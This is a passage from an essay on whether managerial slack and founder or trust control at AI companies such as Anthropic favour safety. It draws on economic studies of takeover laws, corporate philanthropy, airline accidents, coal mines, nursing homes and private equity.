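Dario Amodei could also still lose his job, because the trust elects a majority of the board and the board can dismiss him. But trustees who take their mission seriously should be more inclined to dismiss a chief executive for carelessness than for caution. For him, the term pL in the earlier rule, the chance of dismissal times what he would lose by it, might even become a reason to delay.

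Other controlling founders have no such guardian above them, and their votes protect reckless decisions as effectively as cautious ones. According to the Reuters story, Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve complaints on that subject. At least some outside investors had wanted more care than the founder did but lacked the votes to get it. Founder control at an AI company may support safety while the founder worries about catastrophe, but the next controlling holder may not share that worry.

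Investors seem willing to accept the arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that an AI developer can take power away from investors without scaring them off, at least while they expect it to grow. They don't prove that founder control makes companies more profitable, because founders with the most promising businesses are in the best position to insist on keeping the votes.

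### Guardians who do too little

A guardian who is free to put safety ahead of profit may still not do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies Hart and Zingales's phrase "amoral drift" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hart and Zingales were thinking mainly of takeovers, which special shares can block. An AI company can also face commercial pressure from those it cannot do without, such as researchers who own shares and suppliers of computing power. Tallarita similarly thinks, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), that even inventive structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive.

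Financial pressure could still reach a company controlled by a trust, most obviously through its employees. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure before OpenAI's board took back Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees have Class E shares, and many also own stock that would fall in value if the trust forced a long delay. But Anthropic has recruited many people who worry about AI, and some of them would probably side with cautious trustees. Employees could therefore protect the trust, but that depends on whom the company keeps hiring.

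Suppliers can influence an AI firm without holding votes. Rijo reports that Google can make some of its promised funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and Zinner calculates that $10 billion of Google's financing remains available, subject to conditions. A delay that pushed revenue below a target might therefore cost Anthropic a loan or investment as well as the sales. Zinner adds that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. With $117 billion of new money, Anthropic can also ignore a threat to withhold $10 billion more easily than it could have a year earlier.

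Removing a guardian's financial stake does not give her a reason to be vigilant. A trustee with no shares loses nothing from a delay, but she gains nothing by preventing a disaster that no one would have known was coming. Thousands of employees and shareholders will blame her if she intervenes wrongly, while doing nothing will probably keep her on good terms with everyone she meets at the company. In the earlier rule, her share of the cost, a, is zero, but her decision still depends on s, the value to her of avoiding guilt and blame. A structure that insulates her from investors does not necessarily increase s.

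A trustee also has to know when to intervene. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety, and none of its four trustees made a career in AI safety research. The same is true of the members of the board's safety and risk committee, who are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both bodies depend on Anthropic's managers and researchers to explain what the tests of a new model found.

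Generalist trustees have some advantages. Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis, and Narasimhan comes from an industry that routinely tests products for years before it can sell them. They may be harder to intimidate than a safety researcher who hopes to work in AI again, and they can ask specialists for advice. The founders already have strong views about AI risk, so trustees who shared those views might add less than people who know how large institutions fail.

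A guardian can also have influence without acting visibly. If executives know that the trustees could replace four directors, they may drop a risky plan before it reaches a vote. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish this from a trust that never objects. It would help to publish, after a suitable interval, a record of when trustees asked for changes. Filling vacancies promptly would also help, since an empty seat is one of the few failures that outsiders can see.

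### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026) worry about guardians who impose costs on investors without bearing any themselves. Their cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $326 million and agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Unilever ran the finances and operations but could not appoint most of the board's members, who chose their own successors.

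In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its parent company, Unilever, bore much of the cost, as several American states pulled pension money out of it. In 2022 Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, who could go on selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever. They settled, but in 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about the war in Gaza. By the end of 2025 Unilever had spun off its ice cream business, and the new parent, Magnum, introduced term limits that made the board's chair ineligible to stay.

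This is an unusually clear example of Friedman's complaint. The members of the independent board were spending other people's money on a cause that some of those people opposed, and no shareholder could vote them out. But the board did not get what it wanted, since the ice cream stayed on sale. The case therefore also gives some support to the opposite criticism, that an owner with enough money and patience can wear a guardian down.

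The Ben & Jerry's dispute is an imperfect guide to AI safety. It concerned a political conflict that the company's product did not cause, while a trustee who objects to releasing a dangerous model is trying to prevent harm from the company's own product. Unilever could also forgo sales in one small market. A trustee's decision at an AI developer might affect most of the company's value, so an unjustified intervention would cost far more.

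Suppose a guardian wanted to close a company worth $1.5 trillion because its models carry a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so closing the company would destroy 1,500 times as much value as the harm it avoided, even before counting the benefits to customers. If the chance were one in five, the expected harm would be $2 trillion and closing would be justified. A guardian who would lose nothing from the closure may be too ready to believe the higher estimate, and an executive with $20 billion in shares may be too ready to believe the lower one.

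Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and that this could reduce the value of their shares. Elhauge would say that buyers have already paid less to allow for this. His answer covers the restraint they could foresee, but it is less satisfying if a handful of trustees who are not accountable to shareholders could shut down a company in which millions of people have savings.

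Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's for this reason, although they do not think Anthropic has removed the tension between mission and profit. When Fortune described their argument in June 2026, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust arrangement, while OpenAI's investors had no equivalent power over the foundation. In their view, the supermajority requirement gives trustees room to sacrifice some profit but lets investors stop them if nearly all investors think they have gone too far.

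The larger the majority investors need to end a trust, the more restraint its trustees can impose. If ending the trust takes 80% of investors' votes, the trustees are safe as long as holders of slightly more than 20% support them. If founders with 10% of the votes reliably backed them, the trustees would need only about another 10% from employees, charities or outside investors who care about safety. With a threshold of 60%, they would need about another 30%, and trustees who expected to lose would avoid provoking a vote. Critics who think trustees do too little would therefore want a high threshold, or would want investors to have no power to end the trust.

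Since the share sale, who belongs to the majority may matter more than how large it is. In any vote that counts the Class F share, outside investors have at most 49.9% and cannot form a supermajority without the founders. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, investors have largely lost the safeguard that Fried and Reiter liked. The founders' own shares give them some reason to stop trustees from wasting a fortune. But if enough employees agreed, the founders could also overrule trustees who wanted a delay that the founders opposed.

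## What managers do with slack

Founders who can outvote their investors, and perhaps overrule their own trustees, can use that freedom to delay a dangerous model. They can also use it to work less, build a bigger company than investors want, fund causes they like or develop AI faster. Elhauge's argument depends on a fair amount of this slack benefiting the public, and economists have some evidence on how managers use it.

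### Bigger companies and quieter lives

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Michael Jensen argued that managers with spare cash tend to expand their companies. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has funded every project likely to earn what investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would like this money back, but managers prefer to keep it because a payout shrinks what they control and may force them to ask investors for money later. Pay and promotions also tend to grow with the company.

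Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Higher prices in the 1970s left oil companies with more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling. They kept exploring even though the average return was too low, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. An AI company could likewise overinvest in data centers. If it puts a spare $10 billion into a data center that returns 6% a year when investors could earn 10% elsewhere, the investors forgo about $400 million a year, while the managers get to run a larger company.

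Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) found that managers with more slack had less appetite for expansion. Their paper, *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991 to discourage hostile takeovers. Under these laws, a buyer without the target board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or buying its assets. Many buyers in the 1980s planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the target, so the wait made bids much harder to finance.

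Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had gained protection. The data covered about 1,000 manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995.

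At protected companies, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for office workers. Managers closed or sold fewer old plants and built or bought fewer new ones. Both yearly rates fell by about two percentage points, the first from about 9% and the second from 6.5%. The companies did not grow overall, and productivity and the return on capital declined. The only sign of empire-building was a rise of roughly 10% in employment at head offices and other administrative sites.

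Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager wants a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one is a lot of work. The slack also benefited other people, mostly those the managers dealt with, and office staff gained more than factory workers. This fits Elhauge's view that managers respond to those around them. The pattern is less encouraging for people who will never meet the manager, including most potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

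An AI executive who wanted a quiet life might release models slowly, which would look like restraint. She might also avoid telling her engineers that a model they had worked on for a year had failed a safety test.

A manager may have less room to be comfortable when her firm faces competition. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same kind of takeover law and found that operating performance fell significantly only in industries with little competition. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies also rose only in those industries. If AI developers are similar, competition discourages waste, but by Roe's reasoning it also makes costly restraint harder to afford.

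These results describe average managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that research on acquisitions finds more empire-building, perhaps because managers who like to expand make more acquisitions. Someone who has founded an AI company and raised billions of dollars for it is probably less interested in a quiet life than the average manager.

### Good causes that managers choose

In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013) looked for signs of managerial slack in companies' good works. They measured these using ratings from KLD, a research firm that lists each company's strengths and concerns in community relations, diversity, treatment of employees, the environment and the social benefits of its products. A company's score is its strengths minus its concerns.

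In their model, a manager weighs payouts to shareholders against projects she enjoys. The weight she gives to payouts is

ω = α(1 − τ)(1 + η)

where α is the share of the company she owns, τ is the tax rate on dividends and η measures how closely shareholders monitor her. In 2003 Congress unexpectedly cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. With no monitoring, a manager who owned 0.3% of her company would have seen ω rise from 0.195% to 0.255%, because she now kept more of each dollar paid out. Projects that shareholders did not want became more expensive for her.

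The model predicts that companies whose managers own a moderate stake will cut wasteful spending most. The tax cut barely affects a manager with almost no shares, and one with a large stake has little wasteful spending left to remove. Cheng and colleagues sorted 503 large American companies into three groups by how much of the company their top executives owned. By the end of 2004, scores in the middle group had fallen 0.32 points further than in the low-ownership group and 0.49 points further than in the high-ownership group. These differences are modest, at 14% and 22% of a standard deviation. By 2006, the gap with the high-ownership group had widened to 0.64 points, and the gap with the low-ownership group had narrowed to 0.23.

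Cheng, Hong and Shue also compared companies where shareholder proposals to strengthen governance narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Chance largely decides a vote that close, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In the year of the vote, scores grew about 0.6 points less where the proposal passed. The published version of *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (2023) adds that companies with moderate executive ownership gained more in value than others after the tax cut.

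Cheng and colleagues present this as evidence of wasted money, but it also supports part of Elhauge's argument. Managers with slack apparently did things that a social responsibility rater approved of but shareholders would not have chosen, and they did fewer of them as their interests moved closer to shareholders'. The study does not measure how much good those things did. A company can lose a point on the rating without anyone outside it being worse off, and none of the five categories was designed to measure a small chance of catastrophe.

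Charitable donations can show whose preferences guide a company's spending. *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2014) examined giving by Fortune 500 companies from 1997 to 2006. Companies gave more when their chief executives had personal connections to charities, and less when those executives owned more stock. About two-thirds of the companies gave to charities affiliated with the chief executive. On average, these gifts cost more than the executive's use of the company jet and other perks combined.

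Shareholders seem to have disliked the charitable giving. According to Masulis and Reza, investors valued an extra dollar of company cash 8.1 cents less if the company raised its giving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile. The loss was more than twice as large at companies without independent boards. Share prices also fell 0.87% over three days when companies first disclosed charity awards linked to their officers and directors.

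Elhauge expects good causes to replace perks, but many of these chief executives got a larger perk from supporting the good cause. A donation can still help its recipients even if the executive gets a seat at the charity's gala. But executives who fund AI safety may choose research or institutes they already know, and there is no particular reason to expect that work to lower risk the most.

Donations may also weaken directors' oversight of the executive. Masulis and Reza found a 69% overlap between the causes companies supported and the charitable interests of their independent directors. Where the two matched, chief executives tended to receive unusually high pay. Cai, Xu and Yang (2016) report in *Paying by Donating* that gifts to directors' charities are large and mostly escape notice because companies need not formally disclose them. If an AI company funds a safety institute run by one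 of its directors, the money might support excellent research but also make that director slower to object to a rushed launch.

Cutting such gifts would not necessarily make an AI company safer. Masulis later reports, in *Private Benefits and Corporate Investment and Financing Decisions*, that companies invested more after the 2003 tax cut and hedge fund campaigns had reduced their giving. This is good news at most companies, but an AI developer would probably put some of the extra investment into training larger models.

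### Why well-run companies can look more responsible

Ferrell, Liang and Renneboog (2016) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Socially responsible firms*. They found that companies with fewer agency problems were more socially responsible, meaning those that held less spare cash, tied pay to performance, protected minority shareholders and had no controlling shareholder whose votes far exceeded their stake. They used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of governance from other differences between companies. They also found that more responsible companies were worth more.

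Their evidence is broader than Cheng and colleagues'. *Socially Responsible Firms* (Renneboog, Liang and Ferrell, 2014), an earlier version, describes data from 59 countries and links better environmental and labor protection to pay that depends more on performance. If slack were the main source of good works, protection should be worse where pay depends more on performance.

Both sets of findings can be true. In a summary also titled *Socially Responsible Firms*, Ferrell and Liang (2017) explain that they measure the average effect of agency problems, while studies of sudden changes within one country measure the marginal effect. Suppose a well-run company spends $100 million on cleaner factories and safer workplaces because this pays for itself. A badly run company neglects half of those opportunities, so it spends only $50 million on them, plus $10 million on projects its chief executive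 likes. The well-run company spends $40 million more in total, as Ferrell and colleagues would predict. If investors then take firmer control of the badly run company, the $10 million disappears, as Cheng and colleagues would predict.

The same could happen at AI companies. A developer that answers closely to its investors might test more than a careless rival where customers pay for testing, yet still refuse a delay that would protect only outsiders. Ratings that add up a company's safety efforts would show the extra testing but could easily miss the refused delay.

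The finding about controlling shareholders is a warning for companies like Anthropic, whose founders have a far larger share of the votes than of the profits. But probably few of the controlling shareholders in a worldwide sample took power to protect the public, so the average may be a poor guide to founders who did.

### What executives bargain for

Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that managers will help outsiders even when the law lets them. They examined how chief executives and directors earn their pay, keep their jobs and find new ones, and concluded that these incentives discourage them from protecting outsiders beyond what benefits shareholders. Managers could still have slack on this view, but Bebchuk and Tallarita expect them to use it for their own benefit.

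One of their tests concerned the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In 2019 its members pledged to run their companies for the benefit of customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies and found that most chief executives had not asked their boards before or after signing. They infer that the executives did not expect to change much. Most of the companies' governance guidelines continued to put shareholders first, including many revised in the following year. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* recounts that six days after the announcement, the Roundtable clarified that the pledge was "not a repudiation of shareholder interests".

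*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita, examines more than a hundred company sales to private equity firms under state laws that let managers consider workers and communities as well as shareholders. Private equity buyers often cut costs, so workers had reason to worry. The executives and directors negotiated gains for shareholders and for themselves, but rarely asked for protections for anyone else. The few they obtained were mostly too weak to matter.

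This is strong evidence that managers won't be very generous just because they are allowed to be. It may understate how generous they are at other times, since shareholders pay close attention during a sale and buyers compete mainly on price. The managers were also negotiating their own futures, often with their next employers. An AI executive who delays a model at a company that isn't being sold faces less temptation, although she may still lose a launch bonus.

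In his reply, *The Inevitability and Desirability of the Corporate Discretion to Advance Stakeholder Interests*, Elhauge calls Bebchuk and Tallarita's position "shareholder exclusivity" and denies that any of their arguments answers his analysis. His original theory is consistent with the finding that managers are seldom generous, because it requires only that they sometimes behave better than shareholders would make them behave. If managers almost never sacrifice profits, letting them do so costs investors little but also does little for the public.

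Bebchuk and Tallarita think the costs are larger. They argue that shielding managers from shareholders hurts performance, which is roughly what Bertrand and Mullainathan found after the takeover laws. They also worry that faith in benevolent executives will delay legislation that would protect people better. Such a delay could be serious for AI, because a law can bind every domestic AI company, while one executive's restraint applies only to her own. If a government postponed a law because it trusted her, the public could be worse off even if she kept her word.

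The Roundtable study suggests judging AI companies' promises by whether the companies changed anything binding. Anthropic does better than the Roundtable's signatories here, because its charter and its trust take some control away from investors. But a company can adopt such a structure long before it has to give up a profitable model.

### Using slack to go faster

An executive needs slack to speed up AI development only if investors want her to spend less. Investors have mostly been eager to fund it, as Anthropic's $117 billion from new shares shows, so most of the race so far has not depended on slack. This gives some support to the hope that slack will favor safety, because while investors want speed, managers need slack mainly to slow down.

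In October 2022, Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, published a letter asking the company to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit capital spending to $25 billion a year. Two days later, Meta announced plans to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023 and said nearly all of the increase was for AI computing capacity. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. Investors were also unhappy about falling revenue and heavy losses on virtual reality, so the drop was not a reaction to AI spending alone.

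Mark Zuckerberg might have lost his job as chief executive if he had not controlled Meta's shareholder votes. He still made some concessions, laying off thousands of employees and cutting 2023 capital spending to about $28 billion. Meta's share price almost tripled that year, so investors may have been wrong to object. Slack let him decide how quickly to cut back, and he kept more of the AI program than some shareholders wanted.

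The rule for when a manager would delay a model also applies to overspending on one. In the earlier example, wasting $1 billion of investors' money on an oversized training run would cost the manager $6 million, the same as a delay that costs them $1 billion. She will go ahead if being first, or proving that a bigger model works, is worth more than $6 million to her.

Suppose 100 executives run AI companies. Fifteen would each give up to $10 million of their own money to delay a dangerous model, 25 would give up to the same amount to train a bigger model than investors want, and 60 would pay for neither. If each choice costs an executive $6 million, there will be 15 delays and 25 oversized training runs. If investors then become quicker to dismiss managers who defy them, and the personal cost rises to $16 million, there will be neither. If 25 executives were willing to pay for delays and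 15 for bigger models, the same loss of slack would eliminate 25 delays and 15 oversized training runs.

Slack enlarges the effect of managers' aims, whatever those aims are. It does not make them care about safety.

The two kinds of decision may also affect rivals differently. If one company trains a much larger model, its competitors may feel they have to match it, and their investors will probably pay for them to catch up. Rivals are less likely to copy a delay, because they gain customers by going ahead. So even if equal numbers of executives favored speed and restraint, slack could speed up the industry as a whole.

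### Whose aims

The people in charge affect how companies behave. Cheng and colleagues describe Apple, whose social responsibility score was between 4 and 6 in the early 1990s and fell to 1 around the time Steve Jobs returned. He cut the company's social responsibility programs. Apple was close to bankruptcy, which would have put pressure on any chief executive, but the score stayed low for most of the following years. Google's score rose after it went public and promised 1% of its profits to social causes. Cheng and colleagues also cite research finding higher scores at companies whose chief executives support the Democratic Party.

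The process that selects leaders of AI companies probably favors people who want to move fast. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company that builds it, and investors are unlikely to back her if she does. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If ten equally well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, whether it is taken depends on the most optimistic of them, who is also more likely than the others to have underestimated the danger.

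Managers who worry about AI won't necessarily show restraint either. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies then built more powerful models. Their leaders could have been sincere, because an executive may fear powerful AI and still think her own company should build it first.

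Suppose an executive thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if her company builds the most powerful AI first and a 10% chance if a rival does. The two companies are equally likely to win, so she puts the overall risk at 7.5%. A delay for safety work would lower her company's risk to 2% but raise the rival's chance of winning to 70%. By her estimate the overall risk would then be 7.6%, so she does not delay. If the rival is in fact as careful as her company, and its risk is also 5%, the true overall risk is 5% without the delay and 4.1% with it.

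She would have made the world more dangerous because she slightly overrated her own company. The mistake is easy to make, since she sees her own safety team every day and knows her competitors mainly through their products and former employees. Outside evaluators who tested several companies' models could help correct it.

The people around an executive also influence what she does with her slack. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, protected managers raised pay most for office staff, so an AI executive might use her slack to give her researchers what they want. Some will want more time to study a model's failures. Others will want more chips or the prestige of working on the most capable model, and rivals can offer them jobs if they don't get it.

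Hiring and pay can influence how a company's employees react to safety delays. If a safety researcher finds a serious flaw three days before a launch, her colleagues may resent her for the delay or be grateful that she caught it, depending partly on how their bonuses work. A team that receives its bonus only when the model ships on time will lose it whenever the chief executive delays the launch for safety. The chief executive could pay the bonus anyway when a safety finding causes the delay, but she would then need someone outside the team to confirm that the finding was real.

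## Evidence on safety when investor pressure rises

AI companies are too young, and catastrophes too rare, for anyone to measure how shareholder pressure changes the risk of a catastrophe. But factories, airlines, mines and nursing homes have recorded injuries and deaths for decades. If managerial slack protects people, safety in these industries should get worse when investors or lenders press managers harder for money. It often does, although some kinds of pressure seem to make companies safer.

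### Hitting the forecast

Investors can react harshly when a listed company's quarterly profit falls short of analysts' forecasts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether managers let safety worsen when they are close to missing a forecast. They illustrate the pressure in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) with eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

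Caskey and Ozel could not observe pressure directly, so they looked at companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, assuming that many of these had strained to do so. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly injury reports from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that barely made the forecast, compared with 3.69 at the others. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5 to 15% higher at those that barely made the forecast.

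Injuries rose most where output per employee was higher and where the company had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so this is indirect evidence that managers were cutting safety. The larger weakness is that pressure is inferred from results. A factory with an unexpectedly busy quarter could have tired workers and just enough profit to meet the forecast, without any manager having traded safety for profit. But some companies that pushed equally hard and still missed the forecast ended up in the comparison group, which would make the measured gap in injuries too small.

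Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by a scholar named Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. An airline that is close to its goal may be tempted to skimp on maintenance, while one that is far from it has little reason to, since the savings would not close the gap.

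### When cash runs short

Managers may also neglect safety because the company is short of money, even without pressure from investors. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (roughly, the share of revenue left after operating costs) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it probably does not arise just because better-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

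The effect seemed to come from small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones, perhaps because federal inspectors watched them more closely or they could borrow more easily. But her averages work out to only about 980 accidents in thirty years, around 120 of them fatal, and she could not establish from these that large and small airlines differed.

She got a clearer answer from incidents, which are hazards, such as near misses, that did not end in an accident. Airlines reported about 87 incidents per million departures in the 1980s, compared with about three accidents. Small airlines reported 4 to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, but large airlines reported more incidents in more profitable years. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report hazards that a careless one ignores.

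Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. Higher debt could be a symptom of some other problem, and Cohn and Wardlaw caution against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

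They therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped renewing many loans, which hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

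The results imply that injuries fall by 8.4 to 11.9% when a company's cash flow rises by one standard deviation. The oil test covers only 19 producers, and none of the tests is a true experiment. But a hidden cause could explain the results only if it had similar effects in three unrelated situations.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that each standard deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. If injuries reduce a company's value, some of the missing precautions would have paid for themselves. A company that is short of cash may skip them anyway, because the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to prove. An AI company that is short of cash could similarly drop tests that its investors would want in the long run.

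When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more say in its decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the resulting pressure to cut costs with worse safety for ordinary employees. AI companies also depend on lenders and suppliers, which is a reason to examine more than their shareholders' votes.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices went up. High prices gave the mines more cash to spend on safety but also made it more expensive to stop work, and the second effect was stronger. When mines received extra cash without a stronger reason to produce, injuries fell. Similarly, AI companies in a boom can more easily afford to delay a model, but they lose more sales by doing so.

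### Two results from private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. They watch managers more closely than scattered shareholders can. Their purchases should therefore be a good test of what happens when managers lose slack, but research on nursing homes and research on workplaces have found opposite effects.

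Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government insurance program for older people, between 2000 and 2017. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, deaths rose by about 2%, but this would understate the harm because the homes had also started to take healthier patients.

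To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on patients' tendency to choose a nearby nursing home. They compared patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home with similar patients who lived relatively close to a home with a different type of owner. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11%, which amounts to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

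The 11% figure assumes that living near a private equity home affects patients' survival only by making them more likely to go there. That assumption can't be fully tested, though the two groups were similar in age, sex, marital status and measured health. Private equity firms also choose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes they passed over.

The staffing changes help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move around and keep them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses for the sickest patients, whose care declined less. Deaths rose proportionally more among healthier patients. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at homes with heavy debts.

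Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite for employees. Of 285 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, they found 244 with workplaces in government injury records. For workplaces with records from both before and after the purchase, they compared injuries with those at similar workplaces in the same industries. The injury rate fell by 11.1 to 15.0% from the four years before a purchase to the four years after. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also became 22 to 29% less likely to find a serious violation, which suggests that the fall wasn't simply due to companies reporting fewer injuries.

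Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had focused on the main business and collected much more information about operations, sometimes including injuries. The owners had a financial reason to reduce injuries, which interrupt production and lead to fines. Companies whose injury rates fell further were also more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. The main weakness of this evidence is that private equity firms choose their targets, and may choose companies that are about to become easier to improve.

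A purchase also frees managers from quarterly forecasts. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders traded often. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues reported no fall at companies that were already private, and linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure. In the later version, they call any such conclusion speculative. If their first explanation is right, safety improved because managers faced less pressure from one group of investors, while another group supervised them more closely.

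The two studies also differ in which owners private equity replaced and in who got hurt. Factory owners pay for at least part of an employee's injury, but nursing home patients often cannot judge their care or move elsewhere, and the government pays most of the bill. Gupta and colleagues cite other research finding that private equity increased nurse availability at homes facing more competition and reduced it at homes facing less. Close supervision by owners seems to help when they lose money from poor safety.

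### Coal mines and rare accidents

In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied a risk closer to the one people fear from AI, because their data separate likely accidents from unlikely ones. They followed 4,257 American coal mines. Some passed from private owners to listed companies, and others belonged to companies that went public. Federal inspectors must visit underground mines at least four times a year, and they rate each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident.

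After a mine came under the ownership of a publicly traded company, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while more dangerous violations did not clearly increase. Miners produced 13.2% more coal per hour, and the extra violations appeared mainly at the mines where productivity had risen most. Managers apparently took more of the risks that they could expect to have no serious consequences.

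Deaths rose by 0.097 per mine per year, compared with a sample average of 0.022. A mine that started at the average would go from about one death every 45 years to one every eight. Its managers could still run it for several years and report higher output every quarter without a death.

Companies choose which mines to buy, so something else may have changed at the same time as ownership, although violations were not already rising beforehand. The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for violations because deaths are rare and a few accidents can change it considerably. Only 68 of the 1,411 parent companies were ever publicly listed.

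The damage occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders then struggle to tell bad luck from bad management, so managers who fear for their jobs push for output. This complicates the earlier idea that investors' ignorance gives managers slack. A manager whose investors cannot see why profits fell may feel less free, because she cannot prove the drop wasn't her fault.

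The difference between listed and private owners also showed up only at mines near the company's headquarters. Private owners seem to take more care when they live among the people who could be hurt, much as Elhauge would expect of the timber owner who has to face the neighbors. The study suggests that distant shareholders make mines more dangerous. But because the private owners are mostly spending their own money, it doesn't show that hired managers would make mines safer if shareholders left them alone.

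### Options and recalls

Companies have often given chief executives stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive with options gains as the share price rises above the fixed price, but loses nothing more as it falls further below. Suppose a share costs $100 and a careful product launch would keep it there, while a rushed launch has an even chance of sending it to $130 or $60. The rushed launch would lose shareholders an average of $5 a share. But an option to buy at $100 would be worth an average of $15 after the rushed launch and nothing after the careful one.

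*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) argued that stock options make executives less careful about product safety. The researchers studied 386 chief executives of listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. The companies made food, drinks or medical devices, and the researchers counted recalls of products that could harm customers' health (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*). Companies were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them, after two years in which options made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay.

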